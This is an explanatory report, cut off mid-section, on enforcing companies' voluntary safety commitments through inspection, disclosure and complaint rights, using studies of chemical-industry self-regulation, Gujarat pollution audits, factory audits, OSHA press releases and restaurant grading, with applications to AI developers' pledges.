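# Inspections, Public Disclosure and Complaint Rights as Ways to Enforce Companies' Voluntary Safety Commitments

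## What voluntary safety commitments are and how outsiders can enforce them

A voluntary safety commitment is a promise about safety that a company makes without any law requiring it. Companies often make such promises after a disaster or when legislators start to take an interest. US chemical manufacturers adopted a joint code of conduct in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In July 2023, seven companies that develop artificial intelligence, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to a set of principles at the White House. According to the law-firm commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), the more concrete commitments were to test systems internally and externally for a list of risks and to report the systems' capabilities and limitations to users.

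A safety commitment is voluntary if the company chose to make it, even if a contract or law later makes it binding. Until then, the company that made the promise also pays to keep it, and is often the only party that knows whether it has been kept. Outsiders who want to hold the company to its word can inspect it, publish what they find, or give people whom a breach could harm a right to complain.

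Suppose a restaurant chain advertises nut-free kitchens, though no law requires them. In an inspection, someone outside a firm's management examines its sites, systems, records or staff. For example, an allergy charity could send someone to check the chain's cupboards and suppliers' invoices. Public disclosure means publishing findings about a named firm, whether the firm or someone else does so. The charity could post online that the high-street branch keeps almond flour next to the wheat. A complaint right entitles someone to have an alleged breach examined by a body that must respond. A diner who reacts to a dessert could write to the restaurant association's complaints panel, which would have to investigate and reply.

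In AI, evaluators are the outside bodies that inspect a developer's models or safety practices. Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication. An affected party is anyone a breach could harm, such as a worker, user, supplier or neighbour. Rules of standing determine which affected parties may bring a complaint. A remedy is what a successful complainant obtains, such as repair, payment or a change of practice. Inspectors and complaint bodies both depend on people willing to give them information, and those people risk retaliation, which is punishment for doing so.

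Inspections, public disclosure and complaint rights don't punish a firm directly. A sanction is a harm the firm suffers because of a breach, such as a fine, lost sales or expulsion from a trade body. Disclosure may lead to a sanction if customers buy less from the firm, but often somebody needs a legal hook, which is a rule or contract that lets them act against the firm.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

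Inspections and complaints differ in who looks for problems. The usual terms for this distinction come from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which is about how the US Congress monitors government agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) summarise the distinction. "Police patrol" oversight is centralised, active and direct. Congress reads documents, commissions scientific studies, observes agencies in the field and holds hearings, all of which is costly. With "fire alarm" oversight, Congress instead sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies for it.

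McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms were the more efficient choice for Congress. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) restate the argument that a Congress that waits for complaints has not necessarily abandoned its job, and that an agency may behave better from the start if it expects someone to complain.

An inspector who makes routine visits sees only the places she chose on the days she came. A firm that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, and she may spend much of her budget on firms where nothing is wrong.

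The gaps in an alarm system are easier to overlook. It works only if somebody notices a breach, recognises it as one and takes the trouble to report it. Diners without allergies won't complain about the almond flour, and a diner with an allergy will complain only after eating it. These gaps matter a great deal for promises about rare disasters. If an AI company skips a test that it promised to run before releasing a model, no user is visibly worse off that day, and its own staff may be the only people able to raise an alarm.

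Complainants also have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon take an example from work by the economist Canice Prendergast: students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but never when he marks them too high. A professor who relies on complaints therefore hears only about marks that are too low. Similarly, users of an AI system have good reason to complain when a safety filter blocks a harmless request, but little reason to report that it let through a dangerous request of their own. People who complain too often may also be ignored. Cameron and Gordon describe an analysis of appeal courts in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often, hoping to draw in the Supreme Court, that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. In their own model of elections, a challenger's warning about an incumbent can inform voters well, but only if voters can verify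 it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls it fake, and voters often disregard it.

An alarm is much more useful when someone can investigate it, as a patrol would. The two are better seen as complements than as alternatives, although McCubbins and Schwartz had reason to stress the effort saved by relying on alarms, since Congress has a great many agencies to watch. An overseer with only a handful of firms has less need to limit its patrols.

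### What happened when the chemical industry checked itself

The American chemical industry's safety commitments under a programme called Responsible Care went for years without outside inspection or real sanctions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created the programme in October 1989 to improve public opinion of the industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known study of the programme, reports that the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

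Every member of the association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Companies submitted a self-assessment every year, signed by their chief executive, but the programme did not require a third party to verify it. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, though one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements.

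King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed anything, using emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US manufacturers must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, calculated whether each facility emitted more or less than expected that year for its size and line of business, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

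Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members, but the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter model that controls for fixed differences between firms. The estimate from that model relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warn against claiming strongly that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

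The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990. Members continued to improve at about their earlier pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned outside critics' attention towards the companies that had not joined. They also describe how membership can hide poor performance, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from the rest when all of them display the same badge.

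The study's models explain little of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. The codes also covered more than toxic emissions, and the early record on accidents looks better. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 that correct for which firms chose to join put accident rates at members' plants well below those at comparable plants. The evidence therefore doesn't show that unchecked promises never work, but King and Lenox found no sign that this one helped with toxic emissions, the outcome they could measure best. They could measure emissions only because a law forced manufacturers to publish them, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

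The trade body, by then the American Chemistry Council, later added the missing outside check, as described in a preliminary draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). From 2005, independent, accredited auditors visited members' headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete the audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors certified management systems, confirming that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

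The finished article of the same title (2019) compared members with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

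The two studies undermine the idea that adding any outside auditor will turn a weak promise into a strong one, but they do not show that inspection does not work. These auditors examined paperwork and procedures, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, lists impartial evaluation of compliance second among the things effective programmes need. The first is coercive power from outside the industry, whether pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation.

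### Legal hooks

Outsiders can use the law to enforce a safety commitment even when no law required the company to make it. They have used, or could use, a contract, the law against deceiving consumers, or a statute that binds a company to its own published plan.

If a company makes its promise in a contract, the other party can enforce it. Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, in which the parties accept the ruling of a private judge. The 2013 Bangladesh Accord between clothing brands and global trade unions does this. James, Miles and colleagues note in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* that the winner can enforce the ruling in the other party's home country. But a contract generally protects only the people who signed it, so a factory worker who did not sign usually cannot start an arbitration and depends on a union to do it.

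Consumer-protection law can be used to enforce a company's promise even if the company has no contract with anyone. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, and the states have nearly identical powers. *Those AI Commitments* applies this to the White House pledges of 2023. The FTC can act whether the promise appeared in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, and even if the company was free not to make it. The FTC has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which governed transfers of personal data from Europe. Careful drafting is not a complete defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer rather than how a contracts lawyer would read it.

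This means of enforcement has weaknesses, however. The same commentary concedes that the pledges rely on words like "developing" and "prioritizing", and that most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested its reading of such promises. The deception also has to matter to consumers. A promise about how a company guards its models against theft may be very important to the public but make no difference to anyone choosing a chatbot. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, though many state laws allow them to. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under that Act, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Google and Facebook.

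The last way to make a commitment enforceable is a statute that requires a company to publish a safety plan and makes it unlawful to depart from that plan. The company still decides most of what the plan contains, so the commitment remains largely voluntary, but nobody has to prove that a consumer was misled. California's SB 53 does this for developers of the most advanced AI models. The state's attorney general enforces it, so outsiders depend on that official's willingness to bring a case. Another danger is that a company will write a shorter, vaguer plan if it knows the law will hold it to every sentence.

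### When a breach does not pay

Detection and sanctions can make up for each other, up to a point, and a simple condition shows how. Let G be what a firm gains by breaking its promise, p the probability that the breach comes to light and leads to a sanction, and S the size of the sanction. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, a breach does not pay if

p × S > G, or equivalently S > G / p.

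Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a test that it promised to run, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding out. To make skipping the test unprofitable, the sanction has to exceed $50 million / 0.10, or $500 million. If the sanction is $400 million, the expected penalty is $40 million, and the company still gains $10 million on average by skipping the test.

If a complaint right adds a second, independent 10% chance of detection, the breach stays hidden only when both channels miss it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability of detection rises to 19%, and the necessary sanction falls to $50 million / 0.19, or about $263 million.

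This calculation assumes that inspectors and complainants detect breaches independently. If complainants notice only what inspectors would have found anyway, detection stays at 10% and the sanction needed to deter a breach stays at $500 million. If the two channels never catch the same breach, detection rises to 20% and the sanction needed falls to $250 million. A complaint right is therefore most valuable when it is open to people who can see what inspectors cannot. Better detection cannot deter a breach, however, when the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain. If the law caps the fine at $10 million, a company that gains $50 million from a breach profits even if it is certain to be caught. Responsible Care in its early years was an extreme case, because expulsion was only a theoretical threat and better detection by the association alone would have changed little.

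The condition is a rough guide, because firms face more than fines. A company with a damaged reputation can lose customers, staff and political goodwill even when there is no legal basis for penalizing it, which effectively adds to S. But reputation has this effect only if the public knows which company to blame. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole. A firm that breaks its promise then shares the reputational damage with its competitors.

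Enforcers also make mistakes. Suppose a company that keeps its promise still has a probability q of being punished for breaking it. Keeping the promise then has an expected cost of q × S, and the condition becomes (p − q) × S > G. With a 19% chance of detection and a 4% chance of wrongful punishment, the sanction in the example has to rise from $263 million to about $333 million. Because these commitments are voluntary, companies can avoid the risk of wrongful punishment by promising nothing, so severe and error-prone enforcement could lead them to stop making promises.

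Finally, using p means assuming that everyone would recognise a breach when they saw it. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices. A plant manager who had cut paper use and a neighbour who lived downwind could agree on every fact and still sincerely disagree about whether the company had met its commitment. Settling that disagreement requires more precise wording or someone with the authority to decide what the words mean, and a larger fine provides neither.

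## Inspections: who inspects, who pays and what is found

How likely an inspection is to uncover a breach depends on who chooses and pays the inspector, whether she warns the firm before visiting, which sites and activities she may examine, and whether she can see records and talk to people there. Afterwards she writes up her findings, sets a deadline for repairs and, ideally, returns to check them. A firm with something to hide can interfere at each of these stages.

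### Choosing and paying the inspector

The easiest way for a firm to weaken an inspection is to hire a lenient inspector, which requires no bribery. If firms choose and pay their own inspectors, strict inspectors lose clients to lenient ones.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much this matters, working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's high court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and reported the results to the regulator.

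As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

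The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
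- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, which could be compared directly with the auditors' reports. Under those rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers, and that 73% fell in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. A reading just under the limit was easy to invent and probably attracted less attention than a much lower one.

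The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors taking over the work cannot explain the drop.

Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, they polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's penalties, which gave mainly the worst violators a reason to cut pollution. Plants more than ten times over a limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under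 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over.

The estimated fall in pollution is less secure than the estimated fall in false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations.

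They also could not say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks some of their work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors too.

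In each year of the experiment, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit, even though the regulator could close them for it. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others apparently preferred to risk the penalty. The researchers found signs that, among plants under the old rules, those that submitted no audit included some especially dirty ones.

Private factory audits have a similar problem with payment. Many brands ask their suppliers to follow a code of conduct, a list of standards for working conditions, and hire auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined which factors are associated with the number of violations that audit teams record. The data covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, according to a later summary by the same researchers. Teams recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid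 for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, and when the team had been to that supplier before.

These teams were not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment. A buyer might pay for audits mainly at factories it already distrusts, which would make buyer-paid audits look stricter than they are. The researchers also counted the violations that auditors recorded, which may not match those that existed. Still, the result on payment fits the Gujarat findings, and the other results suggest that paying auditors in a way that doesn't reward leniency is not enough if the team lacks the skill to notice faults.

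The result on returning teams favours sending new inspectors each time, but in a complicated business new inspectors have to learn how the place works. Duflo and colleagues make this point about financial auditors, who need time to understand a client's books, and suggest that they might keep a client for more than a year even if someone other than the client assigns them. This compromise is harder to strike when there are only a few firms to inspect and each is rich enough that an inspector would want to keep it as a client.

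### Notice, scope and access

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and the new rules, so a plant could switch on its filters or turn down its boilers for the day. Random assignment did not prevent this. The engineers who repeated the readings avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

A less noticeable way for a company to weaken an inspection is to limit its scope. The company can offer its newest site, leave out subcontractors, or agree only to an examination of its procedures, as under Responsible Care. It is unclear how much inspectors miss when they don't visit the site. *A Randomized Experiment of Offsite Compliance Monitoring Activities in Environmental Regulations*, a trial planned for 2026, is intended to compare desk audits with site inspections of wastewater facilities in Wisconsin.

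Access to records and staff matters most for promises that a firm can break without leaving physical evidence. A manager can keep a second set of time sheets, sit in on interviews or tell workers beforehand what to say. Inspectors who choose interviewees from the firm's payroll will miss any workers the firm has left off it.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

Ali Enterprises was a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, whose main customer was the German retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified it under SA8000, a private standard covering areas including wages, child labour, and health and safety. On 11 September the factory caught fire. The fire killed over 250 people according to *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012), and nearly 300 according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard.

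Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had visited the factory before it received the certificate. WSR Network, a group that campaigns for worker-led monitoring, writes that the inspectors spent several days there.

The auditors may have seen a factory staged for their visit. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, that extinguishers were there only on days when auditors came. Other workers told the *New York Times* that they had been ordered to lie to foreign buyers' auditors. The factory had reportedly never registered many of its workers as employees. This testimony comes from survivors and campaigners after a disaster, and nobody can now verify all of it, but Social Accountability International itself confirmed the certificate's date.

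Staging cannot explain everything the inspectors missed, because a factory can't temporarily add a staircase the way it can hang up an extinguisher. WSR Network argues that the safety hazards were plainly visible, which would mean that the inspectors either failed to recognise them or let them pass.

The commercial arrangement gave the auditors little reason to be strict. RINA sells certification, and a certifier that often refuses certificates is likely to lose customers to one that doesn't. RINA had also subcontracted the audit, so the company named on the certificate had not inspected the factory itself. Accounts differ on who certified the factory. WSR Network writes that Social Accountability International hired RINA and certified the factory, while Social Accountability International stated that RINA issued the certificate and that a separate agency oversaw certification.

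An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that, once the factory had its certificate, neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to make it safer. That is probably too strong, since the owners of a certified factory still have reason to fear a fire. But it fairly describes the buyer's position. Without a certificate, KiK would have had to ask whether the factory was safe or admit that it did not know. With one, KiK could treat the question as settled, and false assurance can be worse than none because it discourages further checks.

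### Findings, repairs and the return visit

After the visit, a firm can try to soften the report. It can dispute a finding, ask the inspector to call a violation an "observation", or tell her that it will soon choose next year's auditor. The suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit in Gujarat shows how far this pressure can go without being obvious in any single report. A report is harder to soften if the inspector records raw measurements, photographs and the times she took them, because someone else can then check her conclusions against her evidence.

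Repairs cost money, so firms also have reason to argue about deadlines. A factory might promise a new fire door by March, then ask for an extension, and still be waiting for a part in June. Missing a deadline may be cheaper than meeting it unless missing it has consequences, as it does under the contract behind the factory inspections in Bangladesh.

A return visit is the only way to know whether a repair was made and has lasted. A firm can weaken this check by making a temporary repair, or by getting the inspector to accept a photograph or an invoice instead of coming back. It also helps if a different person makes the return visit, because the original inspector has signed a report and may not want to discover that she missed something.

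### What repeated visits can find

Suppose an inspector has a 30% chance of noticing a particular defect on any one visit. If each visit is independent of the others, two visits both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 51%. For n visits the chance is

1 − 0.7ⁿ.

Inspectors find the defect 83% of the time with five visits and 97% of the time with ten, even though a single visit often misses it.

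This only works if the defect is there to see. If the firm hides it before every visit, the chance of noticing it falls from 30% to zero, and any number of visits will still find nothing. Most firms can probably hide some defects and not others. Suppose a firm that knows the dates can hide 60% of its defects each time, as with the extinguishers at Ali Enterprises, but not the remaining 40%, such as missing exits. For a defect picked at random, the chance that n announced visits find it is

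0.4 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

| Number of visits | Chance of finding the defect, unannounced | Chance of finding the defect, announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 66% | 26% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 39% |

One surprise visit finds about as many defects as four announced ones. Two surprise visits find more than any number of announced ones, because announced visits can never find more than 40% of the defects. An organisation that can afford only a few inspections should therefore push harder for the right to arrive unannounced than for an extra visit.

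Repeat visits might add little even without staging. The same inspector with the same checklist will tend to miss the same things. Gujarat's auditors came three times a year under the old rules, but they had as much to gain from a false report on the third visit as on the first.

### Why more inspections changed little in Gujarat

Even an honest inspector who finds violations may have little effect on how firms behave. Alongside the auditor experiment, the same researchers also tested visits by the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

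The researchers attribute this to where the extra inspections went. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, many of these inspections could have led to little even when they found a violation. In terms of the earlier condition, they raised p, the probability of detection, for plants where S, the sanction, was small.

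Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to the experiment to estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model, unlike the finding that the extra visits had only a weak effect. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so it could have targeted its visits better.

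Better use of existing data could help regulators choose which sites to inspect. The E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, built a model to predict which American facilities were most likely to break hazardous-waste rules. According to the lab's early results from a trial, inspections of sites chosen by the model found 82% more facilities with serious violations than inspections of sites chosen in the federal environmental agency's usual way, at no extra cost.

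Assigning auditors at random helped in one Gujarat experiment because plants could no longer choose friendly ones, but the random visits in the other were wasteful because the regulator couldn't use what it knew to decide where to inspect. A sensible scheme would not let firms choose their inspectors, but would let inspectors go where they expect trouble. It might also keep a few random visits to catch firms that nobody suspects and to discourage inspectors from sparing their friends.

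### Random inspections in California

Random inspections seem to have worked better in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random and inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms went on to have 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no sign that the inspections harmed sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' survival.

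The results are especially useful because they concern injuries. Recorded violations might rise only because inspectors wrote more down, or fall because firms learned to hide them. A fall in both injuries and compensation costs is harder to attribute to changes in recording or hiding, although a firm could in principle discourage workers from reporting injuries too.

The two sets of results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Levine and colleagues compared an inspection with no inspection. Duflo and colleagues added visits in a state where inspections were already common. Nearly four-fifths of the plants in the auditor experiment that filed reports had been inspected in the year before it began. A firm that has not been inspected recently may learn a good deal from a visit, such as which machines lack guards, while one inspected every few months has less to learn and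 may already know how much it can get away with. Inspections may also improve workplace safety more easily than they reduce pollution, since injuries cost employers money and some repairs pay for themselves, whereas a textile plant gains little from cleaning the water it discharges.

The California study also covered small, or at least simple, businesses, which Harvard's summary describes as single-plant firms. The owner of such a firm may well meet the inspector in person and order the repair the same day, whereas in a company with thousands of staff and many sites, the person who meets the inspector may have no power over the budget.

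### From legal duties to voluntary promises

The Gujarat experiments and the California study concern legal duties. Gujarat's plants had to obey pollution limits and submit to audits, and California's employers had to obey state safety law. The study of auditors' traits and the Ali Enterprises case concern private codes, although the factory was also subject to Pakistani safety law.

The lessons about who chooses and pays the inspector should apply well to voluntary commitments. An auditor who depends on a company for work has the same reason to please it whether she is checking compliance with a law or with a promise, and the results from private factory audits are consistent with this. But the remedy is harder to put into practice. In Gujarat, a regulator could tell a plant which auditor to use, whereas a company that has made a voluntary promise usually has to agree to give up its choice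 of auditor. The companies most willing to agree may be the ones with the least to hide. A trade body, a group of large customers or an insurer could make giving up that choice a condition of doing business.

The effects on behaviour carry over less easily to voluntary commitments, because they depend on what happens after a bad report. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when truthful reports made a closure warning or a power cut more likely. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American water-pollution rules and found that an additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants reacted almost as strongly as the one fined. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. An inspector who checks a voluntary promise usually has no power to fine anyone, so a bad finding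 may have little effect unless a contract, a customer or a law imposes a consequence.

Pressure from customers can help improve working conditions. In another 2016 paper based on thousands of private factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that suppliers under codes of conduct improved conditions more when auditors had more training, especially if the monitoring programme also took a cooperative approach. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and when their buyers were more sensitive to it.

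## Publishing what inspectors find

An inspector who cannot fine a firm can still publish her findings. Publication hurts the firm only if someone who matters to it, such as a customer, worker or investor, sees the findings, understands them and does something the firm dislikes. Even then, the firm will improve only if it would rather do that than put up with the reaction.

In January 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. On 16 April it issued $73,275 in penalties and a press release describing missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The local paper ran the story that day, according to a draft study of such releases (Johnson, 2017). A worker who read it could demand a guardrail or look for another job, and the manager of a nearby plant could check the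 wiring there before OSHA inspected it.

This chain can break at any point. A finding might sit in a government database that nobody opens. Readers who find it may not be able to use it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended audience. Readers who understand the information may have little choice. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) recounts a finding by Werner and colleagues (2012) that report cards on nursing homes moved patients towards better homes only minimally. A family may need the home that is nearby and has a free bed. The firm may also respond by improving its record instead of its conduct.

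Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use the information and the firms that supply it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window has a good chance of doing so because diners pass it on the way in.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity improves safety comes from OSHA's press releases. Until 2009 its regional offices had their own rules about when to issue one. In May of that year headquarters told them to issue a release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not tell the public about the cutoff.

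Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design. A plant with a $39,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $41,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the second. If workplaces near the second plant then improve more than workplaces near the first, publicity is the likely reason. The comparison is more reliable because employers did not know about the cutoff, so they had no reason to negotiate a penalty down to just below it.

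Johnson found that inspectors later recorded 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the publicised plant. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Nearby workplaces also had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents after a press release, which suggests that they had fewer such accidents and that employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

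Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* gives the inputs. In the three years after a release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within fifty kilometres, and violations there were about 30% lower. An earlier study had estimated that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Dividing one effect by the other gives

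311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194,

which is close to the published figure, and the rounded percentages may account for the gap.

The conversion is sensitive to its assumptions. The 2017 draft gave the number as "at least 40". That draft also cites a range of 28% to 48% for the effect of an inspection, and using 28% would raise the answer to about 333. But the calculation counts only an inspection's effect on the workplace visited, so 210 is too high if word of an ordinary inspection also makes neighbouring workplaces more careful. Press releases can't replace inspections altogether, because OSHA would have nothing to publicise without an inspection.

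Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety for anyone to attribute a fall in injuries to a press release. The $40,000 penalty cutoff for press releases addresses much of this objection, because those other variables would have to change abruptly at that amount. Foulke's objection about coverage is stronger. An employer with a hundred lesser violations might never receive a penalty large enough for a release, even if its workplace is more dangerous than that of an employer that does.

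Johnson found the improvement only where unions were strong, which he measured by state labour laws and by the share of workers in unions in each county. He attributes this to workers using the publicity to demand safer conditions, and to employers making improvements to avoid those demands. Places with strong unions also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one at the cutoff. Johnson (2022), a later presentation of the study, also reports larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. Together, these results suggest that publication works only if it reaches people with some power over the firm.

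A report of a broken voluntary promise might have less effect than OSHA's releases, which reminded other employers that a regulator could visit and fine them. A firm that reads about a competitor's broken promise may have only its reputation to worry about.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, county inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a hygiene grade. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card in the window, while others let the owner decide.

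Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. This result was essential to their argument, since scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous. The fall in admissions meant that kitchens had presumably become cleaner.

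The health finding became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues at first accepted the finding, but began to doubt it while planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They realised that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fluctuate too much to reliably reveal even a 20% effect. They obtained California's hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used data for 1995 to 1999, and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities.

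Data from a longer period showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Contaminated eggs from a single ranch appear to have been the main cause. As the outbreak receded, illness fell in Los Angeles, but it also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
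|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

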